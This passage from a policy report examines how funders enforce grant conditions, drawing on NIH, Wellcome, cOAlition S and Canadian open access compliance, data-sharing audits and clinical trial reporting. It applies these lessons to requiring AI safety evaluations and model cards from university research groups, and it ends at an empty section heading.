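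Power's account predicts that evaluations will drift towards tests that produce scores and logs, and that researchers will keep producing these records after the funder stops checking them. The three-choice model predicts instead that a researcher who gained nothing from the paperwork would stop at once if p and L fell to zero. The end of a condition would therefore be a good time to test the two predictions, provided that no journal or employer had begun to require the same records.

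Auditing need not spoil the work, and Power says it may add value. A group that has to keep its test logs can rerun the same questions on its next model and see whether the model has improved. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) reviews the main criticisms of his original thesis. Critics said the thesis concentrated on Britain, tended to rely on cases where auditing had already had the effects he described, and did not explain how those effects persisted. The second criticism could also apply to studies of safety conditions. A collection of empty model cards would show that token compliance happens, but not how often.

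### How a practice reaches other researchers

None of this explains how the practice would spread. When the pharmacists train their next model on their department's own computer, no condition applies and L is zero. Even with the ready-made test, doing the real work would leave them a net 20 hours worse off than doing nothing. The practice will continue only if b exceeds r or someone other than the funder wants the evaluation.

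*The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000, a reprint of their 1983 article) describes three processes that make organisations in the same field more alike. They are coercive (roughly, pressure), mimetic (roughly, imitation) and normative (roughly, professional norms).

Bodies such as governments and funders can put pressure on researchers who depend on them. If evaluations spread only through this pressure, they should be common in funded projects, rare in similar projects without the funding, and less common once the condition ends. Pressure should also work best where researchers rely on one supplier. A condition on Britain's national supercomputers alone would therefore have a fairly limited effect, because researchers can use other computers.

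Imitation matters most when people can't tell what success looks like. A group that has never evaluated a model may copy a famous laboratory's model card because that seems safer than inventing one. Copying can quickly spread a practice to groups that no funder has pressed, but the copiers see the finished card, not the weeks of testing behind it. A sign of imitation would be cards that reproduce an admired laboratory's headings even where they make no sense for the model.

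Researchers keep their professional norms when they change jobs. If doctoral programmes teach evaluation, and examiners and colleagues come to regard an untested model as sloppy, a researcher may test models without being asked. In the model's terms, b has risen. Evidence of this would be a former student who continues to run evaluations after moving to a laboratory where no grant condition requires them. Changing norms is the most promising route for a funder that wants its influence to outlast its grants, but it is probably also the slowest.

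*The Iron Cage Revisited* (Powell, 2023), a lecture looking back at the article, sets out when the theory should apply. Fierce competition that selects organisations on performance can be enough to make them alike. The three social processes matter where such competition is weaker and the field is well structured. Academic AI research is fairly well structured, with shared conferences, journals and funders. It is less clear how weak the competition is, because research groups compete hard for publications but not usually on how safe their models are.

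Powell also lists criticisms he would make if he were reviewing the article today. One is that a new practice may have to push out an old one, and the theory does not explain how that happens. For example, an evaluation takes time from other work, so a laboratory that prides itself on releasing models quickly may resist it. He also asks what happens when professional groups disagree. Pharmacists might expect experts to judge each answer, while machine-learning reviewers might want a benchmark score they can compare across models.

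Similarity between organisations does not show how a practice spread. In *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, Boxenbaum and Jonsson point out that many researchers treated this similarity as a cause of spread, although in the original theory it was a possible result. If most university model cards looked alike in 2030, a funder would have to show who adopted the format first and why the others followed before claiming credit.

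### When a condition displaces a researcher's own motives

So far we have assumed that b stays the same when the funder imposes the condition. Economists and psychologists have long suspected that outside rewards and penalties can weaken people's own reasons for doing something, an effect called crowding out. Someone who tested models out of a sense of responsibility may begin to see testing as a chore done for the funder.

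Suppose an evaluation takes a researcher 25 hours and is worth 30 hours to them, so they test models voluntarily. The funder then imposes a condition, with L = 400 as before, and b drops to 5 because the work feels less like a personal choice. Doing the real work now means a net loss of 20 hours. If the funder catches 2% of token answers, the expected loss from a token answer is 11 hours, so the researcher switches to giving token answers. Among researchers who never tested their models, the same condition could only help or do nothing, so its overall effect would depend on how many people were already testing.

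Reputation can produce a similar result even if people feel the same about the work. When few groups publish model cards, a good card shows readers that a group is careful, but they may stop giving credit for it once every group must publish one.

In a related argument, Meyer and Rowan say that inspection lowers morale and confidence because it breaks the assumption that people are competent and acting in good faith. Wijen warns that a strong emphasis on compliance with a standard restricts adopters' freedom to find their own solutions, and recommends helping them to adopt the standard's goals as their own. Both claims are theoretical, and neither shows how large the effect would be among AI researchers.

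The clearest study would follow researchers who already evaluated their models before a funder made it a condition. If the condition displaced their own motives, they should do fewer evaluations on projects it doesn't cover, and fewer than they originally did if the funder later drops it. If they kept evaluating at the old rate, the funder would have little reason to worry about displacement.

### When the university bears the penalty

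The model also assumes that the person who does the evaluation bears the loss. Penalties that hold back a university's grant money, as Wellcome's and NIH's can, may fall partly on people who have nothing to do with the AI model. Suppose the loss is still worth 400 hours but only a tenth of it falls on the researcher. A token answer then amounts to 3 + 40q hours for the researcher. Even if the funder caught every token answer, that would be 43 hours, compared with 60 for real work, so no amount of inspection would make the evaluation worthwhile for the researcher. Using the ready-made test would be worthwhile only if the funder caught more than 42.5% of token answers.

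The university can send reminders, supply a template and refuse to submit a final report without a completed card. These steps cost little and would nearly eliminate blank forms, but a research office can rarely judge whether a test of a medical model is any good. The university could instead employ an evaluation specialist to help many groups, which would reduce r for all of them, but it has little reason to pay for one if the funder only counts documents.

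Penalties on universities should therefore quickly increase the number of completed forms, but improve the quality of testing only where the university also provides expert help. Central action can also have side effects. Powell notes that a practice established in a department can impede a different one at a higher level. A pharmacy department with its own way of checking medical software might resist a university template, or give up a better method to comply.

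When computing time depends on meeting a condition, the research group bears more of the loss if it fails, because the group itself needs the GPU hours. But the doctoral student who runs the tests may graduate before the renewal application is due, and the principal investigator who would lose the hours may never have looked at the test questions.

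## Compliance with open access rules

Researchers can meet an open access rule by putting a copy of each paper in a public online archive (a repository) or by publishing in a journal that makes the paper free on its site, often for a fee. NIH and Wellcome have had such rules since the 2000s. Both enforced them loosely at first and later began to withhold money, so their figures show how researchers responded to the same rule as enforcement became stricter.

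### From request to penalty

In 2005 NIH asked the researchers it funded to put their papers in PubMed Central, its free archive, and introduced a system for uploading manuscripts. Compliance with this voluntary request was only 19%. In April 2008 NIH made it a condition of its grants, allowing a delay of up to 12 months after publication so that journals could still sell subscriptions. When Richard Poynder, who writes about open access, questioned the agency by email in 2012, compliance had reached 75% and seemed to be levelling off.

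NIH could refuse future awards to people who broke the rule, but it generally gave them a chance to comply first. When Poynder asked how many warning letters and penalties there had been, NIH replied that it did not collect those statistics. It then became stricter. *NIH To Enforce OA Policy* (Grant) reported that from spring 2013 NIH would delay a grant if any paper from the project was missing from the archive, but the delays to continuing grants began that July.

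In 2006, Wellcome began requiring the papers it funded to be open access within six months of publication. Chemistry World's *UK charitable foundation will cut the grants of scientists* describes three penalties that Wellcome announced in June 2012, when almost half of its papers were still in breach. Wellcome would withhold the final grant payment, ignore paywalled papers when judging an applicant's record, and give no new grants or renewals to researchers in breach. The final payment was typically 10% of the total, according to Bio-IT World's *Wellcome Trust Gets Tough With Grantees Who Spurn Open Access* (2012), so a £1 million project could lose £100,000.

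By April 2014 Wellcome had withheld 63 payments in a year, as Physics Today's *Funding agencies punish researchers who don’t comply with open-access policy* (2014) reported. NIH had not counted the grants it had delayed.

| Funder | Date | Stage | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 2005 to early 2008 | Voluntary request | 19% |
| NIH | End of 2008 | Requirement, about nine months old | 49% |
| NIH | End of 2009 | Requirement | 70% |
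| NIH | 2012 | Requirement | 75% |
| NIH | April 2014 | Nine months after grant delays began | 82% |
| Wellcome | March 2012 | Requirement, about six years old | 55% |
| Wellcome | April 2014 | Nearly two years after the new penalties | 69% |

Wellcome's compliance rate rose by 14 percentage points after it announced the penalties, and NIH's rose by 7. But NIH had a smaller share of noncompliant papers to begin with. That share fell by almost the same proportion at both funders, 31% at Wellcome and 28% at NIH.

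Three in ten Wellcome papers still did not comply with the rule, even though complying took little work and the penalty was large. This may be partly because Wellcome applied its 10% penalty at the end of a grant, so a researcher in the second year of a five-year grant had less to lose immediately, whereas NIH could delay the next year's money. Neither funder exempted a comparison group from the penalties, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the increase the penalties caused.

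### Twelve funders compared

In 2018 Vincent Larivière and Cassidy Sugimoto, who study scientific publishing, reported the first large-scale analysis of compliance in the journal *Nature*. They looked at 12 agencies in Europe and North America and found more than 1.3 million papers that fell under the agencies' rules. About two-thirds were free to read. Roughly half of those were free both in a repository and on the journal's own site, according to a summary by Wareham (2018), in *Do authors comply with funder-mandated open access policies?*

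Compliance varies widely by funder. Price (2018), in *New Article*, reported that about 90% of papers funded by NIH and Wellcome were free, compared with 23% for Canada's social sciences and humanities council. Winter, in *Compliance with Open Access Policy in Canada*, cites figures for the other two Canadian agencies of about a quarter for the natural sciences and engineering council and about half for the Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR), measured less than a year after publication.

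These percentages are approximate because they depend on matching papers to funders, and researchers usually thank their funders in a note in the paper, in whatever words they like. The matching took a lot of work in *Funders' open access mandates* (Céspedes, Hare and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study that Larivière co-wrote. To match papers to 36 funders, the team started with 7.1 million different funder names from the Web of Science, a database of journal articles. These included misspellings, acronyms and individual NIH institutes. The team wrote search patterns for each funder, checked about 1.36 million possible matches by hand and kept about 685,000. Those led to 5.3 million papers, and the database supplied the open access status of each.

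Errors can enter at every step. If a paper doesn't acknowledge NIH funding because its authors forgot, it isn't counted in NIH's total. A Canadian student on a fellowship is only encouraged to publish openly, but may acknowledge the same council as a professor who is required to. The Canadian social science and engineering councils do particularly badly, possibly in part because their joint policy with CIHR covers grants awarded from May 2015, so many of the papers in a 2018 study may have come from older grants.

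Open access status also changes with time. A paper uploaded five years late looks the same in a later snapshot as one uploaded on time. This may help explain why Wellcome reported 69% in 2014 but scored about 90% four years later. Wellcome's rule required a copy in a particular archive within six months, while Larivière and Sugimoto counted papers that were free in repositories or on journal sites. Some of the increase was probably real, but the 90% can't be treated as the next figure in the funders' own series.

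### What raised the figures

Larivière and Sugimoto concluded that compliance depended more on the funder than on the customs of a discipline, and called this a "funder effect". But compliance also varied by discipline. It was almost complete in biomedicine, clinical medicine and health research, and lower in chemistry, engineering and the social sciences. NIH and Wellcome both pay mainly for health research, so their high compliance rates may be partly due to the field.

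Making deposit compulsory, with reminders and better tracking, seems to have raised NIH's compliance rate more than the threat of losing money did. The rate rose 56 percentage points before NIH began delaying grants and 7 points afterwards. However, the delays were aimed at researchers who had not responded to the earlier measures, and who were probably harder to persuade.

NIH also built the check into paperwork that researchers already had to complete. Florida State University's *NIH Public Access* guide tells researchers to give a paper's PubMed Central number whenever they cite their own NIH-funded work in an application or report, so they need the number to get credit for the paper. Cameron Neylon, commenting on Poynder's post, thought this was the main reason NIH did better than Wellcome, though he had not seen the system in use.

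Ease of deposit cannot have been enough by itself. NIH's upload system was already running during the voluntary period, when compliance was 19%.

Much of the compliance involved no action by the researcher. *Top health research funders' guidance on selecting journals for funded research* (Shamseer, Cobey et al., 2021) notes that many biomedical journals have agreements to deposit articles in PubMed Central automatically. NIH told Poynder that publishers did this because the archive was widely read, as a service to authors, or to control which version appeared. According to a comment under the interview, signed by an Elsevier director, more than 60% of the archive's manuscripts came from journals that deposit for authors, but the comment gave no method for the figure. If it is even roughly right, many researchers complied with NIH's rule without having to think about it.

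Third parties account for even more of Wellcome's early compliance. Of the 55% who complied in 2012, 85% did so by publishing in a journal that made the paper free to read, and Wellcome paid the fee. Only about 8% of the total complied in some other way.

Open access was also growing among researchers whom no funder had pressed. This growth cannot explain NIH's jump of 30 percentage points within nine months of making deposit compulsory, but it is a serious rival explanation for more recent gains. Céspedes and colleagues found that about three-quarters of all articles were closed until 2020, after which openness rose quickly, even for papers that reported no funding. *Gold OA continues to drive open access growth as the market matures*, from the publishers' association STM, reports that fully open articles made up 44% of the world's output in 2025, after quadrupling over the decade.

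The funders' rules may have caused some of the growth among unfunded papers, because journals that changed their terms for funded authors often changed them for everyone. To separate this effect from other growth, researchers would need good figures from before each rule began. Céspedes and colleagues cite a review that found many studies of open access rules lack such figures.

### A Canadian archive that few people used

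CIHR is a useful test of whether infrastructure is enough to secure compliance. Like NIH, it funds health research, and it had its own archive, PubMed Central Canada. CIHR's *Tri-Agency Open Access Policy on Publications* page dates its open access requirement to grants awarded from January 2008, three months before NIH's rule became compulsory. Yet only about half of CIHR's papers were free within a year of publication.

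CIHR's archive held very few of the free papers. CIHR took it offline in February 2018, explaining that only 4% of funded studies had been deposited there since its launch, too few to justify expensive upgrades. Most of the free papers must have been on journal sites or in other repositories.

Enforcement was weak as well. University Affairs' *Canada is lagging in open access* reports that there was no way to verify compliance and no concrete penalty for ignoring the rule. The agencies' formal procedure for policy breaches did cover open access, however. Larivière told a Canadian journalist that NIH and Wellcome asked for links to free copies in final reports and that Canada's funders did not. Winter notes that CIHR did ask for a web link or a DOI, the standard identifier for a published article, but it was unclear what happened to researchers who left it out. A DOI is also weak evidence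 of open access, since paywalled papers have them too. A PubMed Central number is stronger evidence, because a paper has one only if it is in the archive.

Canada's experience is good evidence that building an archive is not enough to secure compliance, but weaker evidence that a lack of penalties was the reason compliance was low. CIHR's papers were still within the 12-month delay that the rule allowed, so some will have become free to read later. Publishers may also have had less reason to send articles to a small national archive than to the American one. If so, CIHR lacked NIH's automatic deposits as well as its penalties.

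Canada has since revised the rule. The Government of Canada's *Tri-Agency Open Access Policy on Publications (2026)* applies to grants awarded from January 2027 and requires every eligible university to publish an open access strategy. A strategy may help researchers, but a university could publish one without making any more papers free to read.

### Free to read and fully compliant

Since 2021 cOAlition S, a mainly European group of funders, has required immediate open access under a policy called Plan S. Its members include Wellcome, UKRI and the Gates Foundation. According to cOAlition S's *Plan S* (2025), 82% of the articles its members funded in 2024 were free to read, up from 73% in 2021. Worldwide, 53% of all articles in 2024 were free to read.

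The gap of 29 percentage points probably overstates the policy's effect, because these funders mostly support researchers in rich countries whose universities can afford open publishing. Fees and library deals again accounted for most of the open access. Articles in fully open journals made up 41% of the total, and free articles in subscription journals made up another 35%. Only 6% were free solely because of a copy in a repository.

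Four members also reported how many articles met the policy in full, which means that they were free immediately and carried a licence allowing others to reuse them:

| Funder | Articles in 2024 | Free to read | Fully compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard Hughes Medical Institute | 477 | 97% | 90% |
| Gates Foundation | 3,479 | 90% | 82% |
| UKRI | 28,398 | 87% | 72% |
| Dutch Research Council | 5,616 | 90% | 69% |

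An official who only clicked on each link would overestimate Dutch compliance by 21 percentage points. UKRI's data for 2024 are incomplete, but the trend looks positive. UKRI (2024) put full compliance at 63% in 2022, the year its policy began. Gates Foundation staff followed up with authors who had not complied, which accounts for the 69 articles that complied through a repository, about 2% of all compliant articles.

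These are the latest comparable figures. cOAlition S's *Plan S 2025 annual review* (2026) leaves out such figures while the group reconsiders what to measure. The group originally aimed to make everything free by 2021. Chemistry World's *What next for open access as Coalition S scales back its ambitions?* describes its new strategy as more flexible.

Wellcome was not among the four funders with detailed figures, but its checks now take less work and its penalties remain. OA.Works' *Wellcome is using OA.Report to report OA policy compliance* explains that Wellcome uses software to find the papers it has supported and test whether they meet its policy. The University of Leicester warns its staff that Wellcome audits end-of-grant reports and will not accept new applications from researchers whose articles are not open.

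### NIH removes the delay

On 1 July 2025 NIH stopped allowing the 12-month delay. Authors must now make their accepted manuscripts free in PubMed Central as soon as the journal publishes the article. NIH says they can do this at no cost, but many publishers disagree. Almost all the commercial publishers that spoke to GAO, Congress's auditor, for *Federal Research* (2026) said that without a delay they would offer federally funded authors only options that carry a fee. R&D World reports charges from almost $5,000 to almost $13,000.

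GAO estimates that nine American agencies spent a total of about $295 million on publication fees in 2024. The total would have been between $607 million and $715 million if publishers had already been charging for every paper. Grants can cover reasonable fees, but this leaves less money for research. *The NIH 2025 Public Access Policy* (Ryus and Melnick, 2026) warns that the policy could limit who can afford to publish. NIH has considered capping the fees it will pay, for example at $2,000 a paper. According to Newsroom America, NIH said on 3 December 2026 that it would soon propose requiring researchers to share their results as preprints, which authors post online without waiting for a journal.

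Publishers have been more accommodating before. When the Gates Foundation banned delays in 2017, the publisher of *Science* agreed to a one-year trial of open publication for Gates-funded papers. Shamseer and colleagues report that this seemed to prompt other influential journals, including the *New England Journal of Medicine*, to change their rules for Gates-funded authors. But Gates funded far fewer papers than NIH does, so journals risked losing much less subscription income.

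NIH does not appear to have published a compliance rate for the new policy yet. That rate will be unusually informative because the funder and the archive are the same as before, but complying now costs some researchers thousands of dollars. If compliance stays as high as it was under the old policy, NIH has more leverage than the earlier rates could show. If it drops, the earlier rates depended heavily on compliance being almost free.

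### From papers to model evaluations

Depositing a paper is among the easiest tasks for a funder to require and to check. Academics have already written the paper, because they need publications for their careers. Even so, compliance with Wellcome's open access rule was only 55% after it had been compulsory for six years, and a safety evaluation usually takes much more work than depositing a paper.

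A requirement to publish a model card is the AI safety condition most like an open access rule. If a funder asked for a link to the card on every renewal form and withheld GPU hours until it received one, it could reasonably hope to get cards from 80% or 90% of projects within a few years. But the pharmacy group would write its own card, whereas the archive issues the PubMed Central number. A funder could set up a registry that similarly issues a number, but only after a group uploads its test questions and the model's answers, though a group could still get a number for poor questions.

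Funders would find it harder to rely on third parties for AI safety than for open access. Publishers deposited papers because it suited them, and nobody has a similar reason to evaluate a pharmacy department's model for free. A funder could pay specialists to do it, much as Wellcome paid journals, and their evaluations might well be better than the pharmacists' own. But unless the pharmacists worked alongside the specialists, they would be no better prepared to test their next model, which they might build without the funder's help.

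## Compliance with rules on data sharing and trial results

Sharing research data takes more work than depositing a paper. Researchers have to clean the files, explain what each column means, remove anything that could identify a patient and find a suitable archive, usually without getting another publication for it. Checking compliance also takes longer, since somebody has to open the files. Reporting the results of a clinical trial is tedious too, but anyone can check the public registry for them.

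### Open data in biomedical papers

Lawrimore, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Funds Open Data Sharing?*, searched 951,949 biomedical research articles for signs of shared data. All were free to read and published between January 2024 and June 2025. Only 8.7% contained a statement pointing to open data.

The team used a program, oddpub, that searches for typical phrases about data sharing, names of archives, and the reference numbers that archives give to datasets. Data count only if they are in a recognised archive and have a reference number or a permanent link. Spreadsheets attached to the article and offers to send data on request don't count.

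| Articles | Share with an open data statement |
|---|---|
| All | 8.7% |
| With at least one identifiable funder | 11.7% |
| Funded by NIH | 16.4% |
| Funded by UKRI | 17.6% |
| Funded by NSF | 20.3% |
| Funded by Wellcome | 22.1% |
| In *Nature Genetics* | 70.5% |
| In *Genome Research* | 76.0% |
| In *Nature Structural & Molecular Biology* | 86.1% |

When researchers at the University of Edinburgh checked the program, it detected only 61.8% of the open data in papers that had a data statement, and 52% in papers generally. The journal *Scientific Data* describes deposited datasets, so nearly all its articles should count, but the program found a statement in only 65.6% of them. For 69% of all the articles, the team also had to use a text version that often lacks statements printed in the PDF.

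However, a data-sharing statement doesn't prove that the data are available. *An assessment of data and code sharing in research* cites a review of 105 earlier studies, which estimated that 8% of medical papers declared their data public but only 2% made them available. So the figures in the table probably understate how many authors say they share data and overstate how many actually do.

They also depend heavily on the definition of sharing. An earlier study, which used an older version of the same program, found data sharing in 17% of research articles in 2020. Lawrimore and colleagues attribute their lower figure mainly to the newer version's stricter criteria, which exclude most files attached to the article. A funder that counted any pasted test score as a safety evaluation in the first year, and only full results in the third, could see a similar drop even if researchers were testing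 more.

The study can't show which policies work, because it compares funders and journals at a single point in time. *Nature Genetics* requires authors to deposit their data, but it also publishes in a field where depositing data is routine. Researchers who are happy to share may also be drawn to funders and journals that expect it. The study also doesn't test the data policy that NIH introduced in 2023, since many of the papers probably came from older grants.

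Wellcome's 22.1% is far below the roughly 90% of its papers that were free to read in the 2018 analysis, but the two studies are at least six years apart and measure different things. Almost any paper can go in an archive, whereas some articles have no data to share or rely on patient records that can't lawfully be published. If oddpub missed open data in Wellcome's papers as often as it did in the Edinburgh check, the true figure would be between 36% and 43%, or higher still after allowing for incomplete text versions. Some of the remaining gap is probably real, but nobody can say how much without knowing how many of the papers had data to share.

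### A funder tries to collect its data

The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill Trustee Council manages the public damages Exxon paid after its tanker spilled oil in the Gulf of Alaska in 1989. It has funded hundreds of research projects and requires grant holders to make their data public within a year of collection, but it did not specify which archive to use. *A funder-imposed data publication requirement seldom inspired data sharing* (Couture, Blake and colleagues, 2018) describes what happened when the council tried to gather the data.

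From 2012 to 2014, one full-time and three part-time staff tried to collect data from 315 projects that the council had funded between 1989 and 2010. They looked up the researchers, emailed or phoned them, and offered to format the files and write the documentation. They obtained data from 81 projects, or 26%, but only 60 of those provided enough information for the team to publish the data. The 26% is a generous count, because the team counted a project as a success if they obtained any of its data, even if it had produced several datasets.

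Of the 234 projects that sent no data, only four openly refused and three asked for money. Half had replied at least once and then stopped replying. For another 35%, the team had no contact details or never got an answer. In 17 cases, researchers confirmed that the data no longer existed, because of discarded files, obsolete technology or a colleague's death.

The council's written rules did not mention public data until 1994, although it had always treated the research as a public good. The team recovered data from 24% of the projects that ended after the council wrote down the requirement, and in a statistical model that took account of field and age, the written policy was associated with lower recovery. The policy probably did not put people off sharing. The council had tried to collect data for a review in the mid-1990s, which may have led the earlier researchers to put their files in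 order, although the council later lost the data it collected.

The policy may have improved record-keeping, though. Among the datasets researchers sent, those from projects under the written policy were more likely to have enough documentation for publication.

Recovery also varied by field, from 58% in physical oceanography to 20% in fisheries and 10% in social science, though some fields had few projects. Oceanographers often use instruments that record data in a finished format, so sharing it takes little effort. Fisheries researchers may worry that their data will reveal good fishing grounds or lead to tighter catch limits.

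A funder that asked for data promptly would probably do better than 26%, since the team was requesting data from some projects two decades after they had finished. Couture and colleagues point to NSF's Arctic Data Center as a stricter arrangement. NSF requires its Arctic projects to archive their data there or in an acceptable substitute, and checks that they have done so before giving the researchers more money. The centre also employs staff to help with documentation. Couture and colleagues don't give a compliance rate for this arrangement.

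### What data management plans promise

Many funders ask applicants for a data management plan, which describes the data a project will produce and how the researchers will store and share them. NSF has required one with each proposal since January 2011.

Van Tuyl and Whitmire (2016), in *Water, Water, Everywhere*, compared data management plans with what researchers later shared. They obtained the plans for 33 NSF projects at Oregon State University and excluded eight that were for workshops, equipment and other activities unlikely to produce data. For the other 25, they looked for data where the plan said it would be. If they found none, they checked NSF's award page, the researchers' websites and a dataset search engine.

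Each project could earn up to two points on each of four questions: whether an outsider could find the data, access them, understand them, and use them without much reformatting. Nineteen of the 25 projects scored zero. Four earned at least six of the eight possible points, so the groups that shared their data mostly did it well. Of the remaining two, one had put its data under embargo and one had uploaded compressed files that would not open.

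The plans were often weak. Ten promised to put data on a personal or project website, but Van Tuyl and Whitmire found data there in only two cases. NSF also funded four projects whose plans proposed to share data through conference presentations. It had left each research community to define "data" and good sharing, so reviewers had little basis for objecting. The sample is small and comes from one university, and some groups may have shared their data later or somewhere Van Tuyl and Whitmire did not search.

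NIH took longer to require plans from everyone. *Ten simple rules for maximizing the recommendations of the NIH data management* explains that its 2003 policy applied only to projects seeking at least $500,000 a year in direct costs. Since January 2023, every applicant whose research falls under the new policy has had to submit a plan of one or two pages. McNally and Jain (2024), in *CREATING A SUCCESSFUL DATA PLAN*, describe the first year of reviews in one division of the National Institute on Aging, part of NIH. The division set up a team to review plans and coach applicants. Each plan must cover six elements, including the type of data, the archive, the timetable and who will oversee the work. NIH must approve the plan before making an award and then monitor whether researchers follow it.

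Writing a plan has become easier since then. *The DMPTool NIH DMSP Templates Project* describes a template that librarians produced, with example answers for different disciplines. Since 25 May 2026, according to Lawrimore and colleagues, NIH's format has consisted largely of yes-or-no answers. These changes save researchers time on the form but not on preparing the data. The new format may also help NIH monitor compliance, because software can read yes-or-no answers and compare them with the published papers.

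Elsewhere, funders often don't check whether researchers have followed their plans. *Neither carrots nor sticks?*, based on interviews with people at funding agencies, reports that agencies usually don't review this systematically, either during a project or at its end. One interviewee said of the plans, "we don't follow it up", and added that the agency didn't check the plans' quality either.

NIH's policy, as written, goes further, but it is too early to say whether it has increased sharing. Lawrimore and colleagues leave a before-and-after study to future work.

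### Data available on request

Instead of depositing their data, many authors write that they will send them to anyone who asks. Several teams have tested such offers by asking for the data. *Data sharing statements* reports on requests to clinical researchers whose papers said that their data were available on request. *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?* reports on emails to *BMJ* authors who had indicated that others could have their data. *Empirical Study of Data Sharing by Authors Publishing in PLoS Journals* (Savage and Vickers, 2009) describes an earlier and much smaller test, with requests to authors in two medical journals whose rules required sharing.

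| Audit | Authors asked | Replied | Sent data or were ready to |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Data sharing statements* | 419 | 137 | 43 (10%) |
| *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?* | 38 | 16 | 6 (16%) |
| Savage and Vickers | 10 | 5 | 1 (10%) |

In the largest audit, another 49 authors said they would share their data once certain conditions were met. About half cited ethical or legal restrictions, and 15 said the data were proprietary. These may be good reasons, but readers of the original papers would not have known about them. Another 26 authors refused outright. Savage and Vickers reminded the four authors who had refused their requests that the journal required sharing, but none changed their answer.

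An offer to share data may not make a researcher much more likely to share it. *A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses* describes requests to brain-imaging researchers who had not necessarily offered to share anything. About 29% of the requests produced relevant data or information, a higher rate than in any of the three audits above. The comparison is rough because some researchers only had to answer a question, and researchers were more likely to reply to people they knew.

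The pharmacy group could make a similar offer by writing "test results available on request" in its model card. A funder could prevent this by accepting only a link to the results.

### Trial results under American law

Researchers who test a treatment on patients have a stronger duty to report what they found, because doctors may otherwise hear only about the successes. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* summarises the American rules. A 2007 law, detailed in a 2016 regulation, requires many trials of drugs and medical devices to post a summary of their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, within 12 months of the trial's primary completion date. NIH has a similar policy for all trials it funds.

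*The National Institutes of Health Did Not Ensure That All Clinical Trial* (2022), an audit by the inspector general of NIH's parent department, HHS, examined how well NIH enforced these rules. It covered all 72 NIH-funded trials with results due in 2019 or 2020. NIH's own scientists ran half of them, and researchers at universities, hospitals and other outside institutions ran the rest.

| Results | NIH's own trials | Trials at outside institutions |
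|---|---|---|
| On time | 20 | 15 |
| Late | 11 | 1 |
| Missing | 5 | 20 |

NIH's own scientists and researchers at outside institutions reported trial results on time at similar rates, but NIH's scientists eventually reported 31 of their 36 trials, compared with 16 of 36 for outside researchers. NIH began reminding its own scientists about six months before the deadline, and it sent notices about 15 of their 16 late or missing trials. Outside researchers got no reminder before the deadline, and NIH sent a notice about only one of their 21 late or missing trials. That trial was the only one of the 21 whose results were eventually reported.

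Reminders therefore seem to have helped, although NIH's scientists are also its employees and may have had other reasons to respond. Reports still came in late, perhaps because NIH took no further action against people who ignored the reminders. Some researchers also complained that the registry was hard to use and required results in a different format from the one they had used in their proposals.

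Before NIH releases the rest of a grant, US law requires it to confirm that the grant holder has reported any trial results that are due. An official told the auditors that NIH had not withheld money because doing so would stop funding to the entire institution, and that it preferred to work with university staff. Of the 37 researchers or institutions that had missed the deadline, 21 started a new NIH-funded trial before they submitted the old results. Taking away one research group's remaining GPU hours would be a much smaller penalty than stopping funding to an entire institution.

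By February 2022, when the audit was nearly over, researchers had submitted results for 14 of the 25 missing trials. NIH then tightened its procedures. It told the auditors that its systems would automatically check outside researchers' annual reports and that it would withhold the next award until the researchers fixed any problem. For its own scientists, it introduced penalties ranging from a reprimand to dismissal, and it said that all those with results due had since reported them. This was NIH's own account, given only months after the change. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* reports that NIH has sent outside institutions more than 300 letters about possible breaches since the audit.

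The American medicines regulator, the FDA, can also send a warning, follow it with a formal notice, and then impose a fine. The fine was $14,724 per study per day at the latest adjustment cited in the same survey. According to the law firm McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, the FDA has sent 232 first warnings and eight formal notices since 2013, but has never fined anyone. UAEM, a campaign group, says that sponsors have usually submitted the missing results after a formal notice. If so, a credible threat of a fine may be enough, but the FDA has made that threat to very few sponsors.

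The FDA estimated in 2026 that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results in the registry. On 30 March it sent more than 2,200 companies and researchers reminders asking for voluntary compliance. It has since sent stricter letters in at least two cases, to Duchesnay and Addex in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

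### Public warnings and rankings

British universities reported far more of their trial results after politicians put pressure on them. In January 2019, the chair of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee wrote to more than fifty universities and other public bodies, telling them to post the missing results of their drug trials on the European Union's trial registry by that summer. The chair also announced a public hearing where the committee would ask the worst performers to explain themselves.

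*Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities* (Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues, 2022) followed 20 universities through a public website that tracks each sponsor's missing results. In October 2018, the universities had posted an average of 29% of the results that were due. By June 2021, the average was 91%, and five universities had posted all their due results.

The starting figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because it gives a university with one trial the same weight as a university with 61. Across all the trials, the universities had posted 119 of 232 results (51%) in 2018 and 737 of 796 (93%) in 2021. This rise is smaller in percentage points, but the universities still had six times as many results posted. The number of trials with results due also more than tripled, perhaps partly because universities had corrected the records of old trials never marked as finished.

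There was no comparison group of universities free from the pressure, and campaigners and academics were pressing universities at the same time as the committee. But a separate assessment found an average reporting rate of only 28% at 26 major European research institutions. The much higher rate at British universities is hard to explain without the British campaign.

The improvement hardly spread beyond what the committee had asked for. By October 2020, British universities had posted results for only 10.2% of their trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a registry the letter did not cover. Many of those trials were not drug trials, and no regulation required the universities to post their results. Some results may have been available elsewhere. Even so, the letter evidently did not lead the universities to report all their trials.

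Universities' written policies changed less than their behaviour did. Keestra and colleagues scored the policies out of seven, and the average rose from 2.8 to 4.6. The University of Southampton scored zero both times but posted seven of its eight results. Imperial College London kept the same policy but started running workshops and sending reminders, and went from posting 5 of 19 results to 93 of 97. From Meyer and Rowan's account, one would expect good policies and poor practice, but some universities had poor policies and good practice. A funder that judged universities by their policies would have missed most of the improvement.

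Public rankings also continue without government involvement. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a site run by the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, lists American trials with overdue results, ranks their sponsors and adds up the fines that the government could have imposed. The institute runs it because the FDA does not publicly track compliance. The site can exist only because the registry records when each trial ended and whether it has results. A similar site for university AI models would require funders to publish a list of the models they had supported and the dates when evaluations were due.

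### Checks before and after the money is spent

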